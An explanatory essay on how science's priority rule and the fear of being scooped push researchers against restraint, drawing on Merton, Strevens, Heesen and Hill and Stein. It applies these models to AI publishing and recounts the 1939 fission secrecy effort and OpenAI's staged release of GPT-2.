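# The priority rule in science and the pressure against restraint in AI publishing

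## Why science credits the first discoverer: Merton and Strevens

Under the priority rule, which nearly all the sciences follow, whoever makes a discovery public first gets all or most of the credit for it. A researcher who independently reaches the same result a month later gets little, even if they worked as hard and as well. The credit is mainly the esteem of other scientists in the field, which brings prizes, promotion and sometimes a law or disease named after the discoverer. Since the twentieth century, as the philosopher of science Felipe Romero (2017) notes in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, scientists have established priority through peer-reviewed publication. In several fields, including AI, they now often establish it earlier with a preprint, a paper they post publicly before peer review, whose date can support their claim.

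When two or more teams work independently towards the same result, each hoping to publish first, they are in a priority race. Scientists say a team got "scooped" when a rival published the same or nearly the same result before it. The economist Carolyn Stein (2021) studied such races in structural biology and found that winners get more attention than losers, but not all of it.

The priority rule gives competing teams a strong reason not to share what they know, as Strevens (2017) observes in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, and Kellogg Insight (2025) links the fear of getting scooped to rushed results. The rule can also discourage restraint, which here means delaying, limiting or withholding a publication, or the release of an AI model, because it could do harm. A researcher who waits may lose the credit to one who does not. How much that matters depends partly on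 why scientists credit the first discoverer. The sociologist Robert K. Merton offered one explanation in 1957, and the philosopher Michael Strevens offered a rather different one in 2003.

### Merton: recognition as property

Merton's paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, begins with how often scientists have quarrelled over who was first. Galileo accused rivals of stealing his work. Newton fought Hooke over optics and gravitation, and Leibniz over the calculus. Romero lists later disputes over the discovery of HIV, over magnetic resonance imaging and over the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

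Merton took the anger of bystanders in priority disputes, with its talk of theft and dishonour, as a sign that they believed someone had broken a norm, a rule of conduct that scientists hold in common. Henry Cavendish and James Watt, for example, each had a claim to the discovery that water is a compound, and their partisans were still arguing the case in the 1840s, decades after both men had died. Merton thought the obvious explanation, that scientists are vain, could not account for why people with nothing to gain were angry on someone else's behalf. He also noted that many of the people who fought over their own discoveries were modest in the rest of their lives and became assertive only about those claims.

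Merton traced the norm to the purpose of science. Science aims to extend knowledge, so scientists prize originality above almost everything else, and they honour a colleague's originality by recognising it. Recognition is also all that a discoverer gets to keep. Under the sharing norm, which Merton called "communism", scientists are expected to make their results available to all, so the discoverer may neither charge for a result nor reserve it for private use. Other scientists therefore see anyone else who claims the recognition as taking the only property the discoverer has. The philosophers Hannah Rubin and Mike Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, also read Merton as saying that a false claim to priority looks to scientists like attempted theft.

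Economists have reached a similar conclusion by considering incentives. In the account Romero takes from the economist Paula Stephan, a published finding is a public good that everybody can use and its author can no longer sell, so a market gives people little reason to produce one. Credit for being first gives them a reason to produce findings and also to make them public, since peers cannot credit what they have not seen.

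Scientists also expect one another to be humble, and Merton saw that this expectation conflicts with the first. His best example is Charles Darwin, who had worked on natural selection for some twenty years when, in June 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript setting out much the same theory. Two years earlier, Darwin had told the geologist Charles Lyell that he disliked the idea of writing for priority but would certainly be vexed if somebody published his ideas before him. Now he wrote to Lyell that all his originality was smashed, and then that he would rather burn his whole book than have Wallace think he had behaved meanly. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker settled the matter by presenting papers by both men at the Linnean Society that July. On Merton's account, Darwin was ashamed of wanting the credit because he had absorbed both norms, and an honest scientist in his position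 was bound to feel torn.

Merton traced several abuses to the same emphasis on originality. He thought outright fraud, such as forging data, was rare. More often, scientists trim awkward observations or select the ones that fit, practices the mathematician Charles Babbage catalogued in 1830. Some steal ideas, and Merton thought false accusations of theft also did a good deal of damage. He argued that when an institution gives its main reward for originality, some people can be expected to fake it.

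Scientists also found ways to establish the date of a discovery without disclosing its content. In 1610 Galileo circulated an anagram that, once he solved it for his readers, announced in Latin that the highest planet was triple (he had seen Saturn's rings indistinctly). Hooke published his law of springs in 1676 as a string of letters in alphabetical order and gave the solution two years later. Others left sealed and dated manuscripts with a scientific academy, which could open them if a dispute arose. These scientists mostly wanted time to develop an idea before rivals could exploit it, and protecting the public was not a motive. Still, their methods show that a community can honour a claim to priority without requiring the claimant to tell everyone everything at once.

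Merton went looking for quarrels over priority, and most of the cases he collected are about famous men. These cases show that scientists in many fields and countries have treated being first as a matter of right for more than three centuries. They do not show how often scientists do so, because a scientist who quietly drops a claim leaves little for a historian to find. They also do not show how strongly scientists value credit when it conflicts with their other motives.

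### Strevens: spreading researchers over approaches

Merton's account does not make clear why the second discoverer should get so little credit. Scientists who want to honour originality could credit everyone who reached a result independently, or give the runner-up half. Strevens's answer concerns how researchers decide what to work on, before anyone makes the discovery, and he took its starting point from another philosopher, Philip Kitcher.

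Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods and agree that method I is more promising. If each chemist picks the method more likely to work, they all pick method I, and they never find the structure if only method II can reveal it. The community would have done better to have some chemists try method II.

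The size of the loss depends on how each method responds to extra workers. In one of Kitcher's versions, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* sets how quickly extra workers bring it near that ceiling. With *N* chemists, splitting them gives the best chance of an answer whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ < *kN*. This favors splitting when the workforce is large, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when one method is not much better than the other. Suppose there are 20 chemists, the ceilings are 0.5 and 0.3, and *k* is 0.3. The chance of success is about 0.50 with everybody on method I, and about 0.76 with the best split, which puts 11 on method I and 9 on method II.

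Kitcher then replaced his high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of the prize is the group's chance of success divided by the number of people in the group. When too many chemists use the better method, each would have a better chance with the other one, and some switch. The number on method I settles near *n* = *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). For the 20 chemists, that puts 13 on method I and 7 on the other. The community's chance of success is then about 0.75, which is close to the best available and far higher than with high-minded chemists.

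This can fail because some methods may need a critical mass of workers before their chances of success rise much. A scientist who switches alone then gains nothing, and a large community of prize-seekers can stay on method I, just as the high-minded community does. Kitcher's remedy is some autocracy, with laboratory heads who take their whole group with them when they switch.

To keep the algebra short, Kitcher also assumed that the two methods never both succeed, so his model has no runners-up and can't be used to decide how to treat them. Strevens (2003) addresses that question in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. He treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a device for allocating resources among research programmes, and looks for the scheme whose allocation benefits society most. In a passage that Rubin and Schneider quote, he defines the priority rule by two features: scientists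 earn rewards only for actual achievement, never for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement. The second feature suits situations where a second success adds very little, which Strevens thinks is typical of science. Once one team has worked out the structure of a molecule, society gains almost nothing when another team works it out again. Romero credits Strevens's later work, which includes *Economic Approaches to Understanding Scientific Norms* (2012), with describing this as a situation where the winner contributes all, so the winner may as well take all.

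### Four researchers and two methods

An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Four researchers choose between methods A and B. Method A succeeds with probability 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.80 if one, two, three or four of them use it. Method B succeeds with probability 0.35 if one researcher uses it and 0.42 if two do. The two methods succeed or fail independently. The first team to succeed divides a credit of 1 equally among its members, and if both teams succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

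| Workers on A and B | Chance of at least one success | Expected credit, each A worker | Expected credit, each B worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.200 | – |
| 3 and 1 | 0.8375 | 0.206 | 0.219 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.797 | 0.257 | 0.142 |

If all four researchers work on A, each expects 0.20. A researcher who moves alone to B wins outright if B succeeds and A fails (0.35 × 0.25) and wins half the time if both succeed (0.35 × 0.75 × 0.5), which comes to about 0.219. So one researcher moves, but nobody follows, because a second mover would drop from 0.206 to 0.142. The result is three researchers on A and one on B, which is also the split most likely to produce a discovery. They reach it without a planner and without caring about the social optimum.

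Other reward schemes would influence researchers' choices differently. If science rewarded effort, researchers would receive the same reward on either method, so the reward would give them no reason to choose one over the other. Strevens, as Romero reports, also compares the priority rule with a scheme that rewards every programme according to its expected utility. In the four-researcher case, this is equivalent to giving full credit to every team that succeeds, whether or not it is first. Both this scheme and the priority rule spread researchers across the methods, but the priority rule keeps more of them on the better method because the chance of being first is higher there. Strevens concludes that this makes the priority rule more efficient.

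The example supports his argument if B's chance with two workers is raised from 0.42 to 0.52. When every success earns full credit, one of the three A workers now gains by joining B (0.26 against 0.25), so the four split evenly and the chance of a discovery falls from 0.8375 to 0.832. Under the priority rule, the same move would cut that worker's expected credit from 0.206 to 0.176, so the worker stays with A and the chance remains 0.8375.

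With other numbers, the priority rule can fail to produce the best split. If a lone worker on B succeeds with probability 0.25 and the rest of the table is unchanged, three workers on A and one on B is still best (a 0.8125 chance of success, against 0.80 with all four on A). But a lone worker on B expects a credit of only 0.156 under the priority rule, so all four stay on A. A scheme that rewarded every success would move one of them to B. The same problem arises whenever a lone worker's chance of success on B is between 0.20 and 0.32: a split would be better for society, but the priority rule keeps everybody on A. This supports the qualifier in Strevens's claim, as Romero quotes it, that the reward system "roughly" maximises the social good.

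A more general doubt concerns how much the models assume researchers know. The four researchers in the example know everyone's choices and every probability. Kitcher defends this sort of assumption as an idealisation of working scientists' rough sense that a field has become crowded. But Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, two philosophers who re-examined both his model and Strevens's, found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changed the results qualitatively. Weisberg's summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, concludes that the models are not robust enough to support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour. The models still show that people who want credit can, under specifiable conditions, divide their work better than people who only want the truth, and that seems worth knowing. Finding out whether a given field meets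 those conditions requires data that the models do not contain.

### What the first result is worth, and who gets the credit

Romero disputes the premise that a second success adds little. That holds only if the first result is right, and the scientists who award priority usually do not know whether it is. Reviewers check an experiment's design and statistics but do not rerun it. Romero's example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one, people were better at recalling words that they would practise only after the test. A leading journal published this apparent evidence of extrasensory perception after two editors and four reviewers approved it. The methods were not unusually bad by the standards of the field.

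The problem is not limited to unusual cases. When a large collaboration repeated published psychology experiments, about 39% of the findings held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11% of them. Other researchers had cited the papers that failed about as often as the ones that held up. In Romero's terms, the winners took all the credit but may not have made the whole contribution. A second team that independently reaches the same result provides the missing confirmation, but the priority rule gives that team almost no reason to try. The objection is strongest in experimental fields, which are Romero's focus. It is weaker where readers can check a result from the published account alone, as they can with a short proof.

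Rubin and Schneider raise a different difficulty with Strevens's model, in which the scientific community awards the prize to whoever wins the race. In practice, individual scientists credit whomever they believe was first, usually the person whose paper they happened to read, and prestige builds up from thousands of these small attributions. Biologists credit Ernst Mayr with the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, which another author had drawn some thirty years earlier. Social scientists speak of the Schelling model of segregation, although James Sakoda had published a more general version before Thomas Schelling did. Schelling did nothing wrong, but he later wrote an accessible book, and more people came across his version.

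They then built a simple model in which scientists learn of discoveries through their social networks. Prestige accumulates with those who are already well placed, and members of marginalised groups lose out when two people make the same discovery, even though the model includes no differences in skill and no bias against anyone. The same effect can make the division of labour less than optimal. This is again a possibility result. The historical cases make it more believable, but they were chosen because credit was misallocated. If it holds in practice, the credit lost by holding a result back probably varies from one researcher to another, since colleagues may credit a prominent scientist who publishes somewhat late and overlook an obscure one who does the same.

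A simpler limitation is that neither Kitcher nor Strevens accounts for harm. Kitcher maximises the chance of an answer, and Strevens maximises the benefit that discoveries bring. Suppose that the discovery in the four-researcher case brings one unit of benefit and, once public, one and a half units of damage. By dividing labour better, the race for credit raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.8375, which lowers expected welfare from −0.40 to about −0.42.

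The researchers in these models also choose only what to work on. Success and publication are a single event, so a team that has the answer cannot hold it back. That option is easy to add. Suppose the three researchers on A succeed first. If they publish at once, they share a credit of 1. If they hold the result back until the lone researcher on B has finished, they have a 0.35 chance of losing all of it, and their expected credit falls to 0.65. They lose it exactly when the rival publishes anyway, and in those cases waiting only delays publication.

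## Sharing, hiding and rushing: models and measurements

Most research projects produce partial results, such as a method, a dataset or a proof of one step. A team can publish each result as it comes or hold it back until the project is done. Publishing one might help a rival, so the race for credit affects this decision too. Strevens and another philosopher, Remco Heesen, have both modelled this choice, and they disagree about what a team that wants credit will do.

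### Partial results

In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens argues that such a team will keep everything to itself until it makes the discovery, and then publish at once. He also argues that all the teams would accept a pact to share. In his model, a team may never make the discovery, but information from a rival raises its chance of doing so.

A small example with invented numbers shows how both claims can be true. Two teams each have an independent 0.5 chance of eventually succeeding, and if both would succeed, each is equally likely to be first. Receiving the other team's information raises a team's chance to 0.6. The table gives a team's expected share of the credit.

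| | Rival shares | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Team shares | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Team hides | 0.45 | 0.375 |

Each team gains by hiding, whatever its rival does. But both teams do better if both share than if both hide, because sharing makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Strevens sees the sharing norm as the contract that gets scientists out of it. His argument also requires that sharing not speed up one team much more than the other, because a team that expected to lose its lead would have less reason to agree to share.

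Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, doubts that scientists need a contract to make them share. They can claim credit for partial results as well as the final one. Publishing early secures credit for a partial result, but it can also lose them the credit for the final one. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one, and they seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

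Heesen's model weighs these two effects. A project consists of stages that must be completed in order. A team that finishes a stage can publish it, earning the credit for that stage and letting everyone start on the next, or hide it and start on the next stage alone. The time a team needs for a stage follows an exponential distribution, so a team that has worked for a year without success is no closer to finishing than it was on the first day. This assumption is hard to believe of any one project, but Heesen cites several studies in which the output of scientists and inventors fits the pattern it implies.

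In a simple model, two equally fast teams race through two equally hard stages, which earn credits *c*₁ and *c*₂, and one team, the rival, always publishes at once. If the other team finishes stage one first, it can publish, collect *c*₁ and then have an even chance at stage two, so it expects *c*₁ + *c*₂/2. If it hides the result, it has an even chance of finishing stage two before the rival finishes stage one and collecting *c*₁ + *c*₂. Otherwise the rival catches up and publishes stage one for *c*₁, and the two race for *c*₂ on equal terms. The expected credit from hiding is therefore (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 + *c*₂/4, or *c*₁/2 + 3*c*₂/4, so hiding is the better choice when *c*₂ is more than twice *c*₁. With credits of 1 and 1, the team expects 1.5 from publishing and 1.25 from hiding, and with credits of 1 and 10, it expects 6 and 8.

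If both teams hide, each can expect half of the fixed total credit, the same as if both publish, but the project takes longer. If one team alone would need a year on average for each stage, two teams will finish the project in an average of one year if they publish and fifteen months if they hide.

Under Heesen's theorem, which covers any number of teams and stages, teams seeking credit will all publish every stage as soon as they finish it if *c*ⱼ*λ*ᵢⱼ ≥ *c*ₖ*λ*ᵢₖ for every team *i* and every stage *j* that comes before a stage *k*. Here *c*ⱼ is the credit for stage *j* and *λ*ᵢⱼ is the speed at which team *i* works on it, so their product is the credit the team earns per expected month of work. The condition requires each stage to earn a team at least as much credit per month as any later stage. This is stricter than the threshold in the two-team case, which allows the second stage to be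 worth up to twice as much as the first.

A late stage can also tempt teams because it is quick. In one of Heesen's examples, each stage earns 16 credits, but the second takes a third as long as the first. If both teams publish, each expects 16 credits. A team that switches to hiding expects 17 and leaves its rival with 15, so both end up hiding.

Heesen gives no data on how often real fields meet his condition, and he names two reasons why they might not. Scientists tend to reward a result for its value to society, which may have little to do with its difficulty, and the person who puts everything together may get an outsized share of the credit. The theorem also covers only results worth publishing. Strevens objects that raw data and details of technique would stay hidden, and Heesen replies that scientists do share these much less. Heesen also proposes a test to distinguish the two accounts.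 If scientists share because of a contract, a team's direct competitors should complain most when it withholds something. If they share for credit, those competitors gain from the secrecy, and the complaints should come from people working on nearby projects.

Both philosophers treat sharing as a good thing, and for most results it is. But wherever the condition in Heesen's theorem holds, teams earn more credit by publishing at once, even when a partial result is dangerous. In the case with credits of 1 and 1, a team that withheld its stage-one result out of caution and kept working would lose a sixth of its expected credit. Where the last stage is worth much more, teams will withhold early results even if they have no concern for safety. This can look like restraint, but they will stop withholding the results as soon as they have won.

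### When the last step is worth the most

*Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a post on an online forum, applies both models to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It argues that Heesen's condition probably fails there. If one final insight produced a sudden leap in ability, the team that had it would capture most of the value, even if earlier steps were harder. Even if progress were gradual, most of the value would probably come late. Developers would then have reason to hide intermediate results, as in the case with credits of 1 and 10.

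The post here shifts from credit to value of every kind. The same algebra applies to any prize, but a developer that hides a result to protect future profits is racing for money, and changing how scientists award credit would do little about that.

According to the post, developers are unlikely to sign a pact to share everything, because one team may gain much more than another from an exchange and leading groups tend to believe that they are ahead. This would be only a small loss, it argues, since sharing everything could speed up AI capabilities as well as safety. The post proposes a pact limited to safety findings instead. Sharing those should hardly change who wins the race, so any developer with some concern for safety would have a reason to sign.

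This seems right for findings that only make systems safer. The post acknowledges that some safety findings would also help a rival build a more capable system, so a developer could gain by breaking its promise. The post suggests that companies make public commitments that outsiders could hold them to. Someone would still have to decide which findings count as safety findings, and the developers with the most to lose from a broad definition would be well placed to argue for a narrow one. The pact also obliges developers only to publish safe results, not to hold back dangerous ones.

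### Rushing to finish first

The fear of being scooped may also affect how carefully people work. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who has started a project and must decide how long to spend on it. She chooses the time *m* that maximises

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*].

*P* is the project's potential, or how important a perfect result would be. *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, which rises with time, but more and more slowly. The rate *r* measures the researcher's impatience. *π* is her chance of finishing first, which falls the longer she works, and *a* and *b* are the shares of credit for first and second place. She stops sooner when a rival is likely, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when *a* is much larger than *b*.

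Potential multiplies the whole expression, so it gives her a reason to hurry only indirectly, because important projects attract more rivals. Hill and Stein therefore predict that scientists will rush the most important projects and do them worst. The model does not include harm, but a scientist in it who cared only about credit would skip a review for possible misuse. Such a review takes time, as a repeated experiment does, but adds nothing to *Q*.

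Hill and Stein tested their prediction on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. It suits the test unusually well because it calculates or checks several measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts that scientists knew before they started work on it, such as the type of protein and the organism it came from. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th.

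High-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a priority race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner after collecting the data, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, most of the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to work out. Controlling for the size of the molecule reduced the gap by only about 10%, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein's better check compares other scientists with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded consortia set up to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so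 they have less reason to worry about priority. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality of their work should fall with potential as quickly as everyone else's.

The structural-genomics groups' work also got worse as a structure's potential rose, but more slowly. The two kinds of team did about equally good work on low-potential structures. After subtracting the pattern in the structural-genomics groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition makes teams finish over four months sooner and lowers the quality of their work by 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison assumes that hidden difficulty affects both kinds of team alike. If the structural-genomics groups also care somewhat about priority, the true effect on quality is larger than 0.4.

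Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish a project in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who thought they were alone. The group facing a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments. When Hill and Stein put the questions to 8,237 researchers in ten fields, the answers mostly differed in the same direction. These answers are about imaginary projects and come from the small minority who replied, and few scientists like to admit that they would cut corners. But the survey varied the threat of competition at random, which is impossible with the archive data.

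Other scientists eventually repaired about three quarters of the damage by depositing better versions. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required growing new crystals and collecting new data. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the price per structure also varies. The upper figures include every repeated structure, including many that were no better than the original, so the lower ones seem more credible. None of these figures measures the overall effect of competition, which may also make scientists work harder and publish sooner.

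### What losing costs, and what scientists fear

The case for hurrying depends on how much second place is worth. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this with the same archive, which keeps each deposit confidential until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version is public, both have finished the work and neither can have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

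The losing paper received 21% fewer citations over five years, which gave it 44% of the pair's total. Journals caused most of the gap. Losing papers were about 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal, and when both papers came out in similar journals, readers cited them almost equally. Reputation also mattered. A well-known team that beat an obscure one got 65% of the pair's citations, but an obscure team that beat a well-known one got only 46%. This fits Rubin and Schneider's argument that credit tends to go to people who are already well placed.

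Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen to a very promising project. The table's last column covers the races most like the one in the survey, in which a rival published in a top journal soon after the loser had deposited its structure.

| | Scientists' estimate | All data | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
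| Chance that a scooped paper still gets published | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by a scooped paper | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives a rough measure of the overall threat. The expected loss is about 16% of a paper's citations based on the scientists' answers, but about 1% based on the most similar cases. Some respondents may have been thinking of looser overlap that the data don't include, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Hill told Kellogg Insight that scientists think the consequences are "catastrophic when they're probably not".

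The fear is better founded for people early in their careers. In the five years after a lost race, scooped scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations than the winners' work, and the gap was 34% for novices. The penalty also grows with delay. Among teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published, those who carried on lost 28% of citations, and top journals rarely if ever accepted a paper submitted after the rival's had appeared. So a team probably risks less than it thinks by pausing for a few weeks when its paper is already under review, but holding a paper back for a year before submitting it is a bigger sacrifice.

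Journals can reduce the penalty directly. Some, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, have promised not to reject a paper merely because a rival's has just appeared, a policy known as scoop protection. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulated a population of scientists who choose how much data to collect before publishing. When only the first result brought much reward, the population evolved towards smaller samples and less reliable findings. Scoop protection weakened this effect, and so did making each study more work to set up, for instance by requiring scientists to register their plans in advance. Faster journals could make the effect worse. The simulation supports the reforms in principle but does not measure how well they work in practice, and Tiokhin said in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure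 Reliability of Science* that scoop protection is not a panacea.

Structural biologists once had a stronger remedy. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone, so the team could take its time solving the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

### How far the protein data apply to AI

A protein has one structure to find, so two teams that solve it have written nearly the same paper. Some AI research is like this, such as proving a well-known conjecture, but much of it is not. Two teams that set out to improve how a model reasons may end up with different methods, each worth reading, in which case the team that publishes second loses less. A second proof of a conjecture is not even useful as confirmation, so the second team may lose more than it would in biology. The 44% share could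 therefore be too low for research on new methods and too high for proofs.

Publication also works differently in structural biology and AI. In one of Hill and Stein's surveys, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. Most of the penalty for coming second in that field arises because journals turn away the second paper. Journals have less power in AI, where readers may already have seen both papers as preprints.

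The finding about haste probably generalizes better than the numbers. Hill and Stein expect it wherever researchers agree on which problems matter, coming second carries a real penalty, and more time reliably improves the work. Prominent open problems in AI seem to meet the first two conditions, and testing a system for flaws meets the third. This is an inference, since none of the ten fields in their survey was computer science. The data are also limited evidence about companies, which do a large part of AI research and want sales as well as credit. Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be scientific is to be communist*, argue that commercial research is a different activity from academic science.

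## Three attempts at restraint: nuclear fission, GPT-2 and the Partnership on AI

In 1939, some of the physicists studying uranium thought their results could hurt people, and they tried to persuade their colleagues not to publish.

### Uranium, 1939 and 1940

At the end of 1938, physicists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Priority mattered from the start. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) recounts how Niels Bohr protected Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch's claim to have explained the experiment first.

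Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, worried that fission might make a bomb possible. If each split nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. He suggested that physicists might have to keep such results private and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot that he too was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

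The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and asked their journal to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. The journals' files would establish who had been first. A group in Washington agreed to cooperate and leading British physicists promised support, but Joliot replied that the plan came too late. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

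In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Joliot's reasons from letters and later interviews. The French feared that rivals who published would overshadow them, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They thought they needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle, and the team thought a bomb was many years away and expected privately circulated papers to leak. A news agency had wrongly reported that the Washington group had found the neutrons before them, so the secret already seemed to be out. In an interview on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's website, one member of the team remembered the exchange with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication".

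So priority was one motive among several, and these sources cannot show how much it mattered. People explaining a decision decades later may prefer to remember acting on principle. The plan of 31 March offers a partial test of priority's importance, because the French refused it even though it would have preserved a dated record of each discovery. But a dated record in a journal's files gives less protection if a rival outside the pact can publish the result first.

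Szilard kept working on the problem of credit. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked it not to print the paper until further notice. He also told a US government committee that a physicist who had not yet made a name would sacrifice a good deal by not publishing, and ought to receive something in return, such as a higher salary. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones, which Breit expected to publish eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

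Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission. The secrecy may have mattered a great deal. Fermi had by then reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this wrong in their own experiments and gave up on carbon. But Breit made his proposal as France was falling to the German army, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told him he would have opposed it six months earlier. Scientists can therefore combine secrecy with a promise of later credit, but the war had changed so much else that it is unclear whether the promise persuaded anyone.

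### What OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, and that it beat earlier records on several language benchmarks without training on the benchmarks' data. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had voted up. The full model consisted of 1.5 billion learned numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it.

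OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. It knew some researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

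Over the next nine months, OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and looked for harm between releases.

| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger models with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Reported that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
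| November | 1.5 billion | Released the code and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

Four universities and institutes studied the models as OpenAI's partners. In an early test at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had selected some of the model's better output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that extremists could do the same.

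OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. When synthetic text is rare, a less accurate detector can flag more human texts than synthetic ones. If one text in a hundred is synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of human texts, about five in six of the texts it flags are human.

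Synced (2019), a technology news site, dates the final release to 5 November. OpenAI gave several reasons for the release. Other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence of misuse. It said the weights would help researchers detect the model's output, and that completing the process would give other developers a full example to learn from. Researchers at Cornell had also found that readers gave text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 they gave text from the 774-million-parameter model.

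That last argument has a weakness that any staged release could share. The step from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, and the final step raised it by only 0.19. But the final step looks small because OpenAI had already released the smaller models. A developer that compares each model only with the previous release can end up releasing a much more capable model than its first without any single step seeming large.

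The absence of known misuse is also hard to interpret. Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or perhaps the delay deterred people who would have abused it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. No one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February, so this case alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The people who copied it

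By OpenAI's account, several rivals also limited what they released. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called Grover, published research on detecting its text and withheld the largest versions. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the startup AI21 Labs released its own text generator only in a size that was already publicly available. They did this without a binding agreement. OpenAI found it difficult even to talk to other groups, because the systems were proprietary and it was often unclear whom to contact.

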